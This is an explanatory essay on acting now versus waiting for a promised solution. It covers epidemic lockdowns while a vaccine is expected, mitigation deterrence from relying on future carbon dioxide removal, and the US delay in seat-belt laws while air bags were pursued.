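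*Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment* found that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) called for further research in 86% of the device guidance in which it did not recommend routine adoption. But *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* reports that NICE has relaxed its standards of evidence, which speeds up access to new medicines but reduces confidence in their effects. Whether faster access is worth the lower confidence depends on how much patients would lose by waiting and how easily NICE could reverse a mistake.

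### Keeping the choice open while acting

A decision-maker can often get some of the benefit now without committing all the money. The table shows the expected value of several ways to do this in the invented two-period example.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Buy now | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 40 |
| Rent for the first year at 15, then decide | 45 |
| Begin with a cheap first stage, then decide on the rest | 43 |
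| Buy now, with 70 of the cost recoverable | 45 |

Renting gains 5 in the first year and leaves the later decision open. Any rent below 20 is better than waiting. The first stage in the table costs 10 and averts harm worth 8 a year, while spending the remaining 90 averts only 12 a year. It makes sense to begin with the part that does the most good for its cost and postpone the rest.

A buyer can recover some of the cost by reselling equipment, or by choosing a design whose parts a newer system can use. Buying now is better than waiting if the buyer can recover more than 60 of the 100. Palmer and Smith recommend that the original decision to buy expensive equipment, such as hospital scanners, account for the cost of upgrading or replacing it, because better models may arrive quickly.

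These arrangements help only if the decision-maker can really stop. Some stopgaps last for decades, so a rental contract or first stage should have an end date and a named person who will decide what happens next.

A pilot is most useful when people would learn nothing by waiting. If news about obsolescence would arrive anyway, a pilot covering a tenth of the programme is worth 37, slightly less than waiting. But suppose the 50% risk is that the programme stops working after a year, and that people can discover this only by using it. The pilot is still worth 37, while the best choice without a pilot is to buy the whole programme now, which is worth 10.

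## Controlling an epidemic until a vaccine arrives

An expected vaccine can be a reason to do more to control an epidemic now, whereas an expected better drug was a reason for a patient with hepatitis C in 1996 to put off treatment. People who avoid infection until they are vaccinated may never catch the disease, but without a vaccine many of them would catch it later. Lockdowns and other distancing measures therefore complement a vaccine. They are worth more if a vaccine is coming, and the vaccine is worth more if many people are still uninfected when it arrives.

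### Infections prevented and infections postponed

The *basic reproduction number* is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If it is 3, an unchecked epidemic keeps growing until two-thirds of people are immune (1 − 1/3). A lockdown can stop the growth sooner, but it leaves most people susceptible. *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns* illustrates this with a lockdown that cuts the reproduction number from 3 to 0.7. When the government lifts it, too few people have recovered to prevent a new outbreak. Lockdowns therefore have to continue on and off until enough people are immune through infection or vaccination.

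Control measures can prevent some infections even if no vaccine arrives. In the simplest standard model, with lasting immunity and no change in behaviour, an epidemic with a reproduction number of 3 infects about 94% of people. This exceeds the herd immunity threshold of about 67% because so many people are infectious when the population reaches it. Well-timed measures could in principle prevent most of the infections in the 27% of the population above the threshold. For the other 67%, measures without a vaccine mainly postpone infection, which can still save lives if hospitals would otherwise be full.

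Suppose that six months of restrictions during an epidemic postpone infections that would kill 10,000 people, but do harm equal to 3,000 deaths through lost income and missed medical care. The 10,000 people survive if a vaccine becomes usable at scale within the six months; otherwise they die later. Ignoring other benefits of delay, the restrictions are worthwhile if the chance of the vaccine arriving in time is above 30%. A chance above the break-even probability favours acting now in this case, whereas it favoured waiting for hepatitis C patients.

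Whether restrictions are justified can change as time passes. If the vaccine has an 80% chance of being workable, and would take a year on average if it is, the chance that it arrives in the next six months is 31% at the start, 23% after a year without it, and 14% after two years. Restrictions that were barely justified at the start would no longer be, unless trial results had given the government new reasons for hope.

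### A model with four strategies

Doyle, Cumming and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *When should lockdown be implemented?*, using a model of a new disease in a population of one million. They based it on a British COVID-19 model but did not try to reproduce that pandemic in detail. The model is *age-structured*, meaning it tracks people aged 0–19, 20–64 and 65 or over separately, because the chance of needing hospital care depends on age. People who recover are immune for 800 days on average.

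The reproduction number is 3 without restrictions. A partial lockdown cuts transmission by 40%, which lowers the reproduction number to 1.8, and a full lockdown cuts transmission by 70%, which lowers it to 0.9. The epidemic therefore keeps growing under partial lockdown until about 44% of people are immune. A full lockdown shrinks the epidemic, but slowly, because each round of infections is 90% as large as the one before.

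The government in the model tightens or relaxes restrictions when the number of people in hospital crosses a threshold. Doyle and colleagues compared four sets of thresholds.

| Strategy | Start partial lockdown | Start full lockdown | Relax to partial lockdown | Lift all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
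| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 |

Each change takes three days to come into force. The government has to keep a level of restrictions for at least two weeks before tightening and three weeks before relaxing, and it never relaxes while the number of hospital patients is rising.

Without a vaccine, suppression led to the least disease, but the government switched between partial and full lockdown and never lifted restrictions completely. Cautious easing needed only one full lockdown but had a high first peak. Slow control needed two short lockdowns close together. Rapid control needed four, but gave people the longest and most frequent periods without restrictions.

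To rank the strategies, Doyle and colleagues added up the costs of illness and restrictions for every day of the epidemic:

Cost = sum over days of [w × H / 30,100 + (1 − w) × u² / 252.5] + penalty for overfull hospitals

H is the day's hospital admissions, and u is the cut in transmission (0, 0.4 or 0.7). The two large numbers put illness and restrictions on similar scales. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the government cares about illness relative to restrictions. Because u is squared, a day of full lockdown counts about three times as much as a day of partial lockdown. The penalty is negligible while hospitals have room, but it rises so steeply above their capacity, set at 1,250 patients, that it rules out any strategy exceeding that limit.

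The weight w is easier to understand in terms of hospital admissions. At w = 0.5, a day of full lockdown for a million people counts as much as 58 admissions. The figure is about 15 at w = 0.8 and about 234 at w = 0.2. A government that finds 58 too high or too low can change w, and if it does so openly, other people can challenge its judgement.

Hospital capacity can rule out strategies before w is used to rank them. Cautious easing and slow control both had first peaks of 1,052 patients, so neither was feasible when Doyle and colleagues reduced capacity to 1,000.

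### Four beliefs about the vaccine

Doyle and colleagues then varied the vaccine's arrival from 60 to 1,080 days after the start, in steps of 60 days. They also varied its eventual coverage, which in their model combines the share of people vaccinated with how well the vaccine works. For example, 50% coverage could mean a perfect vaccine for half the population or a weaker one for more people. They considered four beliefs a government might hold.

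| Belief | Average arrival | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Radical (speed before quality) | 420 days | 25% |
| Optimistic | 420 days | 75% |
| Pessimistic | 720 days | 25% |
| Conservative (slower but better) | 720 days | 75% |

Suppression was most likely to be best when the government put a high weight on illness, the vaccine came early and coverage was high. When the weight was lower, slow or rapid control was best, depending on the vaccine. Slow control did well at low weights if people expected an early vaccine with high coverage.

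Expected costs fell substantially below those of the pessimistic case only if the vaccine was both early and widely effective. This is because, in a population with no other immunity, 25% coverage lowers the reproduction number only from 3 to 2.25, so the epidemic would still grow quickly without restrictions, while 75% coverage lowers it to 0.75 and the epidemic dies out. Governments therefore need to know how widely effective a vaccine is likely to be, as well as when it is likely to arrive.

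At high values of w, suppression had a high probability of being the best strategy under all four beliefs. A government with such priorities therefore gains little from a better vaccine forecast before choosing a strategy. The forecast matters more to a government with a middle value of w, because its best strategy depends on whether the vaccine arrives early or late.

The model leaves out some costs and responses that could change the ranking. It does not count mental illness caused by long restrictions or harm from cancelled operations. It also does not allow for people becoming more careful as infections rise, or less willing to obey a third lockdown than a first. Voluntary caution would reduce the benefit of compulsory measures, while fatigue would probably hurt suppression most, because suppression needs the longest restrictions. Doyle and colleagues found the ranking largely unchanged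 when they varied the disease's characteristics, but those tests do not cover changes in behaviour.

### Average cost or worst case

A strategy with the lowest average cost can be very expensive if things go badly. To guard against this, a government can choose the strategy with the lowest *95th-percentile cost*, the cost that the strategy has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

The two rules can lead to different choices. For example, suppose the vaccine has a 90% chance of arriving early and a 10% chance of arriving late.

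| Strategy | Cost if early | Cost if late | Average cost | 95th-percentile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 40 | 130 | 49 | 130 |
| Looser control | 60 | 70 | 61 | 70 |

Suppression does better than looser control on average but worse at the 95th percentile. If the vaccine arrives late, suppression means years of restrictions, and many people may still catch the disease in the end.

Doyle and colleagues found the same pattern under the optimistic belief. At middling values of w, suppression did well if the government minimised average cost, considered only the most likely vaccine outcome, or chose the strategy with the best chance of being cheapest. It did less well if the government minimised the 95th-percentile cost, as did slow control at lower values of w. Suppression generally had the widest range of possible costs, because it gained most from a prompt vaccine and lost most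 from a delay.

Planning for the worst case can favour looser measures if the main danger is a late vaccine, or stricter ones if the main danger is that the disease is worse than it appears. According to *Optimal Lockdown Policy with Virus Mutation* (Batista, Emoto and colleagues, 2026), Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis reached the second result with a model in which a government was unsure of several features of an epidemic and prepared for the worst.

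The 95th percentile also ignores the size of losses beyond it. If the chance of a late vaccine in the invented example were 4% instead of 10%, suppression's 95th-percentile cost would fall from 130 to 40, even though the loss from a late vaccine would be the same. A government should consider the size of rare losses as well as any single cut-off.

Doyle and colleagues' worst cases probably make suppression look worse than it would be, because the thresholds stay the same for all 1,080 days. A real government could relax its policy if large vaccine trials failed, but it could not undo past infections if a trial succeeded. Strict early control therefore has some option value that the four fixed strategies do not capture, although lost schooling and business closures can also be irreversible.

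A government can reasonably compare strategies by their average cost if it could afford a long period of restrictions should the vaccine come late. If it could not, because it cannot borrow or because many households have no savings, it has more reason to avoid strategies that could become very expensive. It needs to choose between judging strategies by their average cost and by their cost in a bad case only if the two standards favor different strategies.

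### How expecting a vaccine changes the best policy

In other models, the government can vary the strictness of lockdown continuously instead of choosing among four strategies. *Should the COVID-19 lockdown be relaxed or intensified in case a vaccine becomes available?* (Buratto, Muttoni and colleagues, 2022) compares two governments. One takes account of the chance that a vaccine will arrive, while the other plans as if none ever will and changes its policy only when one does.

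At the start, the government that ignores the vaccine locks down only about half as strictly as the one that expects it. The difference almost disappears as infections approach their peak at about six weeks, because both governments want to slow the growth. After the peak, the government that expects a vaccine is about 10% stricter. The looser policy may turn out to have been right if no vaccine comes, but if one does, the extra deaths at the peak will have been unnecessary.

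Without a vaccine, it can make sense to delay a costly lockdown until many people are infectious, because a given cut in transmission then prevents the most new infections. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* shows that the prospect of a vaccine adds a benefit to acting before the peak. People protected by an early lockdown can later become immune through vaccination instead of infection.

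The lockdown should not necessarily end when regulators approve the vaccine. In the main scenario of Buratto and colleagues, vaccinating everyone takes about ten months. If approval comes in the first seven months of the epidemic, the best policy is to tighten restrictions at that point and relax them earlier than would otherwise be possible. After approval, each infection averted is more likely to be averted for good. But if the whole population can get the vaccine within a month, the government should relax restrictions at once and end them about a month later.

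Fast delivery also makes research more valuable, because a successful vaccine then saves more in lockdown costs. With the ten-month rollout, the best policy is to fund additional vaccine research at the maximum rate for almost three months, then gradually reduce funding. With the one-month rollout, funding stays at the maximum for almost a year.

Buratto and colleagues assume that a vaccine is certain to arrive eventually, which strengthens the case for waiting under restrictions. Garriga, Manuelli and Sanghi (2022), in *Optimal management of an epidemic*, found that a less likely vaccine or a slower rollout justifies looser restrictions even before the vaccine arrives, while lower hospital capacity justifies tighter ones. A poor country with few hospital beds and little chance of early doses would therefore have strong reasons both to tighten restrictions and to loosen them.

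The timing of distancing before a vaccine arrives also matters. *A parsimonious model of optimal social distancing and vaccination during an outbreak* (Gori, Manfredi and colleagues, 2023) compares planning for the whole epidemic at once with planning first for the period before the vaccine and then again when it arrives. Under the whole-epidemic plan, distancing starts early and is very strict, but the government can relax it substantially before the vaccine comes. Under separate planning, a government that puts a high weight on avoiding illness has to keep distancing strict throughout the wait. But the whole-epidemic plan relies on an expected arrival date, so a government that relaxed distancing on schedule could face more infections if the vaccine was late. When vaccine supplies are limited, a government that puts a high weight on avoiding illness can never end distancing completely.

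### When individuals decide for themselves

People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2023) models people who each weigh their own risk of infection against the burden of avoiding others. It calculates the *Nash equilibrium*, the pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

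When people expected no vaccine, voluntary distancing lengthened the epidemic from about 10 disease generations to about 50, where a generation is the average time an infected person takes to recover. People distanced more if they expected a vaccine sooner. If they knew it would arrive after the epidemic had ended, they behaved as though there would be no vaccine.

The chance per unit of time that the vaccine arrives works like a discount rate, as in the act-or-wait calculation. It reduces the expected harm from a later infection, because the vaccine may come first. People therefore benefit from postponing infection, which gives them a reason to distance now.

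More certainty about the vaccine's date also led to more distancing, even when the average date was the same. Schnyder and colleagues therefore recommend that governments publish vaccine timetables as early and clearly as possible. This is good advice only if governments also make clear how uncertain the timetables are. Forecasts in 2020 were wrong by months, and a government that announces a precise date and misses it may lose the cooperation it hoped to gain.

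Individuals in the model distance less than would be best for everyone because they ignore the risk of infecting others. The prospect of a vaccine makes them more cautious but does not remove this problem, so there is still a case for government action.

### Uncertainty about the date

Batista and colleagues modelled changes in how easily a virus spreads. They point out that a perfect vaccine is a special case in which transmission falls to zero, so their results are also relevant to a promised solution that works only partly. The table gives the total amount of lockdown under the best policy, in equivalent weeks of complete shutdown. With no change in transmission, the total is 3.4 weeks. In the last column, transmission has a 2.5% chance of falling each week, so the average wait is 40 weeks. The figures are for a run in which transmission falls in week 40.

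| Fall in transmission | Government knows it will come in week 40 | Date is random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.9 |

If transmission will fall by 50%, knowing the date in advance more than doubles the amount of lockdown worth imposing, but if it will fall by 75%, knowing the date makes almost no difference. The reproduction number probably explains this. It starts at 2.5, so a 75% fall takes it to about 0.6, which ends the epidemic without other measures. A 50% fall takes it only to 1.25, so the epidemic can still grow until about a fifth of people are immune. Holding infections down for an unknown time is much less attractive if the improvement will not end the epidemic by itself.

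Batista and colleagues contradict themselves on a related question, whether a government should be stricter when transmission is equally likely to rise or fall. They write in the abstract and conclusion that this uncertainty reduces lockdown, but in the introduction that it makes lockdown stricter. Their discussion of the results contains both claims. Until they correct this, the paper is not a reliable source for either answer.

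In these models, an earlier, more likely and more effective vaccine generally justifies stricter measures beforehand. How much stricter varies between models, largely because they are built with different values for a life. Buratto and colleagues valued a life at 40 times annual output per person, and the research they cite gives a range of 20 to 150 times. Garriga and colleagues found that this value strongly affects the best policy, and that the policy's timing and strictness vary substantially even within reasonable assumptions. Governments therefore should not take an exact lockdown schedule from any of these models.

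### What happened in different countries

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China and Australia aimed to keep infections close to zero, while Sweden chose less strict measures. Doyle and colleagues report that intensive restrictions controlled the epidemic but caused economic and social harm. Sweden and the United Kingdom had less intense restrictions in the summer of 2020 and suffered more severe disease in the short term. This is consistent with the direction of the models' predictions, but it doesn't establish which policy was better overall.

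Buratto and colleagues cite research which estimated that lockdown measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries. They also cite falls in output of up to 23% in the spring of 2020. Neither figure isolates the effect of government orders. Schnyder and colleagues' model suggests that frightened people would have stayed at home and spent less even without them. A comparison that assumes people would have carried on as normal therefore overstates both the lives saved by lockdown and the output lost to it.

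The period after vaccines arrived is a slightly better test of one prediction. Using data up to May 2021, Buratto and colleagues compared lockdown strictness in the United States, Israel and Germany. No country relaxed its measures as soon as regulators approved a vaccine, and Israel and Germany tightened theirs. The United States and Germany relaxed after vaccinating 15–20% of their people, and Israel after about 40%. Israel's rollout was probably the fastest in the world, but it still took about three months to vaccinate 60–70% of those eligible. All three rollouts were therefore much slower than the one-month rollout for which immediate relaxation is best.

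This matches the model's recommendation, but it is weak evidence that the governments followed the same reasoning. They were mostly reacting to infections and pressure on intensive care, and might have tightened restrictions even if they had not expected a vaccine. The comparison also covers only what governments did, so it does not show whether people were better off as a result.

*Excess deaths*, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years, are the fairest way to judge the results. They do not depend on how each country tested for COVID-19 or attributed deaths to it, and they include people who died because they could not get other care. But the measure depends on how analysts estimate the expected number, and it omits lasting illness, lost education and lost income. A comparison of policies has to include those losses separately.

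The period a comparison covers can reverse its conclusion. A country that suppresses infections will look successful until it reopens, whether it has prevented deaths or only postponed them. A fair comparison has to continue through the waves after reopening and record how many people at high risk had been vaccinated by then. In Doyle and colleagues' model, only slow control or suppression could be best over 360 days, but any of the four strategies could be best over longer periods.

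Countries also differed in ways unrelated to their choice of strategy. Australia could close its borders more easily than a country in the middle of Europe, and some places had many infections before anyone knew the virus was there. Populations differed in age, household size and access to hospitals. A low death toll in a country that suppressed infections is therefore evidence that suppression can work in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that Sweden or the United Kingdom would have had the same result with the same economic and social disruption.

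## When a promised solution displaces action now

The prospect of a vaccine can be a good reason to control an epidemic more strictly, but with other harms, people may treat a promised solution as a reason to do less. Climate researchers call this *mitigation deterrence*. Some people worry that alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could have a similar effect.

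Displacement does harm when the promised solution is late, fails or turns out to be a poor substitute for the measures it replaced. If the solution arrives on time and works as well as those measures, displacement has saved people some effort.

In the invented disease example, suppose separate budgets pay for deployment and development, but news of the research leads the health ministry to cut the available intervention. If the ministry cut nothing, development would avert about 12,200 extra deaths over ten years. Stopping the available intervention altogether would cause about 18,600 more deaths in that time, so the promise of a solution does net harm over ten years if the ministry cuts the intervention by more than about two-thirds. Over 30 years, development would avert about 49,000 extra deaths, more than the roughly 30,000 caused by a complete stop. But there is a 20% chance that the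 solution cannot work, in which case any cut would cause deaths with no offsetting benefit.

### How displacement happens

Carbon dioxide removal means taking carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air and storing it durably. People can do this by planting forests, by burning plants for energy and burying the CO2, or by filtering the air with machines. The last two methods exist only on a small scale, yet climate planners have relied on future removal for years.

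Displacement can begin in the models that inform government plans. Researchers use *integrated assessment models*, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together, to find the cheapest way to keep warming below a limit. At a 5% discount rate, carbon removal that costs $300 in fifty years counts as about $26 today, so the cheapest plan postpones expensive emission cuts and relies on removal later. This delay follows from assuming that removal will be available, even if nobody argues for delay.

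McLaren and Markusson trace this pattern through climate policy since 1992 in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. In the early 2000s, engineers hoped that capturing CO2 at power stations would cut their emissions by up to 90%. Modellers used this to justify a slower move away from coal, and companies built new fossil-fuel plants that they described as ready for capture equipment, but few capture projects got beyond research facilities. Modellers then combined carbon capture with bioenergy, which was supposed to reverse past emissions as well. McLaren and Markusson argue that each technology began as a cheaper option and became unavoidable because governments had put off other action.

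Their history draws mainly on British examples and focuses on promises that fell short. Solar power was once a promise too, and it grew very quickly. The pattern is therefore a good reason to check what a plan relies on, but it can't predict whether a particular technology will fail.

Targets can also displace action if they treat a tonne removed later as equal to a tonne not emitted now. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to reach a net 40 million. It can cut emissions to 40 million, or cut them to 60 million and plan to remove 20 million. Either plan would meet the target, but if removal fails, the second leaves net emissions 50% above the target.

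A promised solution can also displace action within one industry. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, calculate that if permanent removal cost $200 a tonne, offsetting a litre of petrol would cost about 50 cents, roughly a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Many drivers might pay this and keep their petrol cars, which would slow the switch to electric cars and increase the amount of removal needed.

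Some people also gain from delay. A fast move away from fossil fuels would make some power stations and oil fields unprofitable, so their owners have a reason to promote any method that keeps them running. Höglund and colleagues add that today's decision-makers are largely protected from the consequences if the later solution fails. But McLaren and Markusson think that scientists and modellers often make promises in good faith, and that the resulting delay may become visible only in hindsight.

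### Planning for removal that may fail

Grant, Hawkes and colleagues calculated how the best plan changes when CO2 removal might not arrive (*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, 2021). Their main target was a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.75 °C, which allows total net emissions of 800 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2018 and 2100. They first ran their model with removal certain to be available, then with none. The table gives the results at a 5% discount rate.

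| Result for the 1.75 °C limit | Removal certain | No removal |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2030 | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes |
| Yearly fall in emissions in the 2020s | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| New renewable capacity per year | 330 gigawatts | 930 gigawatts |
| Reduction in energy demand by 2030, compared with no policy | 1.5% | 14% |
| Fossil share of final energy in 2030 | 65% | 37% |

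Discounting accounts for much of the gap between the best level of 2030 emissions with and without carbon removal. If the discount rate is 1% instead of 5%, the best level falls to 20.1 billion tonnes when removal is certain, and changes only slightly, to 10.7 billion, when there is no removal.

Grant and colleagues then made removal uncertain. After 2030 it is available with probability p and unavailable with probability 1 − p. The planner has to choose emissions for the 2020s before knowing which, and looks for the lowest average cost:

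Expected cost = p × (cost if removal succeeds) + (1 − p) × (cost if removal fails)

A 20% chance that carbon removal will fail lowers the best level of emissions from 28.6 billion tonnes to about 12 billion, almost the same as if removal were impossible (12.1 billion). A reduction proportional to the risk would give about 25 billion. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021) reports that even a 10% chance of failure turns a 30% cut by 2030 into a 70% cut.

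The hedge is this large because the planner has to stay within 800 billion tonnes whatever happens. As a rough calculation, suppose emissions were 40 billion tonnes in 2020 and fall in a straight line to 28.6 billion in 2030. About 340 billion tonnes of the budget then remain, and if emissions keep falling in a straight line, they have to reach zero by about 2054. That includes emissions from aircraft, cement and other sources that are hard to clean up, with no removal to offset them. If emissions instead fall to 12 billion tonnes by 2030, about 430 billion remain, and emissions can take until about 2100 to reach zero.

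If emissions cuts start slowly and removal then fails, the full model has no solution, because the energy system cannot meet demand in every sector within the budget. That outcome in effect has an infinite cost, so even a small chance of it outweighs any saving. The planner must therefore keep 2030 emissions low enough to meet the limit without removal. This is why 10% and 20% chances of failure lead to nearly the same plan, and why the break-even probability is practically 100%.

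Climate damage does not actually become infinite at 1.75 °C, so a government that could accept slightly exceeding that limit should hedge less than Grant and colleagues' result implies, but still more than if it took carbon removal for granted.

The 2 °C limit allows 1,170 billion tonnes, so a planner who has relied on removal can still meet it after removal fails, but at a much higher cost. The best level of emissions therefore changes more gradually with the chance of failure, which makes a good forecast more useful. Across the study's cases, a 20% chance of failure justified extra cuts in 2030 of between 3 and 17 billion tonnes, with the highest figure at 1.75 °C. Risk aversion, meaning a dislike of variable costs as well as high ones, strengthened the case for early cuts at 2 °C. It mattered less at 1.75 °C, where the planner already had to avoid making the limit impossible to meet.

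Meeting the 1.75 °C limit without carbon removal costs an average of about 3% of world output over the century, with a peak of 5–6% in the mid-2030s. If removal is available, the average is 1%. Grant and colleagues warn that poorer households and regions could bear a disproportionate share of this cost. They also accept that some emission cuts may fail, though they consider efficiency and renewable electricity much better proven than removal.

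Assuming that CO2 removal will either succeed fully or fail completely probably overstates the emissions cuts needed as a hedge, because forests already remove some CO2. A planner who expected partial success would need smaller cuts than one preparing for complete failure.

### Repeated bets on removal

In another scenario, planners expect every decade that carbon removal will arrive in the next, but it never does. They exceed the carbon budget for 1.75 °C by more than 400 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.3 °C of warming. Planners could avoid some of this warming by lowering their forecast each time removal fails to arrive.

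If planners cut emissions quickly in the 2020s and carbon removal then succeeds, they can relax later cuts. Fossil fuel use could then stay level for 40 years before declining, and people in the second half of the century would pay less than if planners had counted on removal from the start. Alternatively, planners can continue the cuts and add removal. That would take another 825 billion tonnes out of the air and bring warming in 2100 to about 1.2 °C, but it would cost about 20% more than the plan without removal. Early cuts therefore have option value, because planners can decide later whether to pay for the lower temperature.

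The dates in these scenarios are no longer realistic. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions have kept growing, so they are very unlikely to fall to 12 billion tonnes by 2030. The calculation is still useful for judging how much a small chance of failure should change a plan with a fixed limit.

In 2020, Duncan McLaren of Lancaster University made a broader estimate for a 1.5 °C target. Besides planned removal that fails, he counted the side effects of attempting removal, and emissions cuts that people skip because they vaguely expect removal to make up for them. The table converts his figures from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of CO2.

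| Cause | Possible extra CO2 by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Planned removal replaces emission cuts, then fails | 180–840 billion tonnes |
| Attempts at removal cause other emissions | 90–490 billion tonnes |
| People skip cuts in the hope of removal | 670–1,090 billion tonnes |
| Combined | 1,360–2,000 billion tonnes |

The combined range is narrower than the sum of the rows because plans that rely on more carbon removal include fewer expensive emissions cuts that people could skip. One side effect is that oil companies can inject captured CO2 into old fields to bring up more oil. By McLaren's figures, each extra barrel stores about 300 kg of CO2 and leads to emissions of 430–570 kg.

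The combined total would add 0.6–0.9 °C of warming at a central estimate of how strongly temperature responds to CO2, and up to 1.4 °C at the highest estimate. These are worst cases, not forecasts. The first row assumes that 70% of planned removal replaces emission cuts and that none of it arrives. The third treats every remaining cut that costs more than $100 a tonne as at risk, so it includes cuts that people could skip, whether or not they have.

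### Evidence on public support

Displacement through public opinion is the easiest kind to test, because researchers can tell some people about carbon removal, tell others nothing, and compare their support for emission cuts. Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and Wolske did this in the United States and found that learning about removal could lower support, apparently by making climate change seem less threatening. But according to Höglund and colleagues, a 2023 review by Carton and colleagues found that such studies have conflicting results, largely because their designs differ, and may provide little evidence about real decisions.

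A survey respondent who has read a short description is in a very different position from a minister with a budget. Edwards and colleagues also report that few people are familiar with removal, so its effect on public opinion is probably still small. However, experiments on the public cannot rule out displacement by other routes, since an energy ministry can count future removal towards its target without any change in public opinion.

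It is also hard to know what governments would have done without the promise of carbon removal. They have repeatedly missed their targets for cutting emissions, and the promise could only have displaced cuts they would otherwise have made. Höglund and colleagues describe an opposite risk, "removal deterrence", in which fear of displacing emissions cuts holds back removal while emissions remain high.

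### How much removal exists and how much is needed

Rejecting carbon dioxide removal entirely would conflict with current climate goals. Edwards and colleagues found that every net-zero scenario uses billions of tonnes of additional removal a year, because some emissions will remain. Emission cuts still contribute at least 80% of the effort in cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5 °C within about a decade. After that, only large-scale removal could bring warming back to 1.5 °C.

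People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 5% of gross emissions. Almost all of this comes from established methods, mainly forestry. Newer methods such as direct air capture together remove only 2 million tonnes. Country pledges for all methods add up to 3.6 billion tonnes a year in 2050, compared with about 8.8 billion in the most ambitious scenarios.

The newer methods have been growing by 40% a year. At that rate, they would reach 70 million tonnes a year in about 2036, but those scenarios require that amount in 2030. They could still reach the 3.5 billion tonnes needed in 2050 if they kept growing that fast for more than twenty years, but growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. Existing projects and those under construction would provide 8.4 million tonnes of capacity in 2030, and in recent years companies have built only 20% of the capacity they planned. Demand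 is also fragile, because Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for newer methods and recently adjusted the pace of its purchases.

These figures support spending more on removal now, while planning emission cuts as though much of that removal may not happen. The two policies are compatible if the money for removal does not come from the budget for emission cuts.

### Separate targets

Most countries set a single net target, which doesn't show how much they expect from emission cuts and how much from carbon removal. With separate targets, a government sets one for emissions and another for removal, as e-mc2.gr's *How Separate Climate Targets Can Help Avoid Overreliance on Carbon Removal* explains. It can also keep an overall net target.

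The invented country that promised net emissions of 40 million tonnes could instead promise to emit no more than 45 million and remove at least 5 million. If removal failed completely, it would emit 45 million tonnes rather than 60 million.

Höglund and colleagues recommend fixed, separate targets for the short and medium term. They would also let companies offset fossil emissions only with permanent storage, because carbon in a forest can return to the air if the trees burn.

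Governments have made only limited progress on separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. Negative Emissions Platform's *Creating Demand Signals* reports that the European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change supports such targets and that a few governments are starting to use them. The Netherlands has set yearly removal volumes for 2040–2050, though these are indicative and so weaker than binding targets. It also wants separate EU targets for emission cuts, temporary removal and permanent removal. The Platform is an industry group whose members would benefit from guaranteed demand, so its support for separate targets is weak evidence that they prevent displacement.

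The main advantage of separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal is that voters and investors can see how much a plan relies on removal and what will happen if removal fails. A government can still set an easy emissions target or miss a strict one, and fixed targets may raise costs if removal becomes cheaper than the remaining cuts.

Markusson and colleagues similarly criticize the common statement that the world must "do both", meaning cut emissions and remove carbon. In *Beyond ‘doing both’*, an opinion piece from December 2025, they argue that this means little unless people say how much of each they want. Some statements they collected gave removal and cuts equal standing, while others put cuts first but did not say how large they should be or when they were due. They want governments and companies to state the limits of removal, the cuts each sector has to make, and which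 remaining emissions are acceptable. They suggest that "at least 80% from emission cuts" would be a good start.

They do not test whether clearer wording changes policy, and they accept that it won't prevent displacement without regulation, public planning and separate targets. They also write that displacement could be causing an overshoot of 0.3–1.5 °C, citing McLaren as well as Grant and colleagues. The upper figure is slightly above McLaren's maximum, and both sources describe what could happen by 2100 if removal fails, not an observed effect.

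### Air bags and seat-belt laws

American road safety is an older case in which a promised solution may have displaced an available one. In December 1970, the Australian state of Victoria made wearing seat belts in cars compulsory. Road deaths there fell 13%, from 1,061 in 1970 to 923 in 1971, though other changes may have contributed. New American cars had belts too, but few people wore them.

US regulators put much of their effort into air bags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. They proposed a rule in 1969, then spent 15 years in disputes over it with manufacturers, courts and successive administrations. No state required adults to wear seat belts until New York passed a law in 1984. Air bags were required in all new cars only from the 1998 model year.

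About 25,000 people a year were dying in American cars, and a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to close to half by 1990, after most states had passed belt laws. By a simple calculation, the same increase a decade earlier would have reduced deaths by about 17%, or roughly 4,000 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the drivers most likely to crash are often the least likely to obey a belt law. Even if the effect were half as large, a ten-year delay would have led to about 20,000 additional deaths.

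Air bags were less effective than their supporters had hoped. In 1977 regulators estimated that automatic protection (air bags or self-fastening belts) could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Later crash data showed that an air bag without a belt reduces a driver's risk of death by about 14%, less than a third of the reduction from a belt.

The pursuit of air bags may have helped delay seat belt laws. It took up political attention, and a device that needed no cooperation made it easier to give up on persuading people to wear belts. But public dislike of compulsion is a better-supported cause of the delay. In 1973 Congress authorised extra grants for states that required belt use, but none did. Federal rules then led manufacturers to fit most 1974 models with a device that prevented the car from starting until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers disliked it so much that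 Congress barred regulators from requiring it in 1974.

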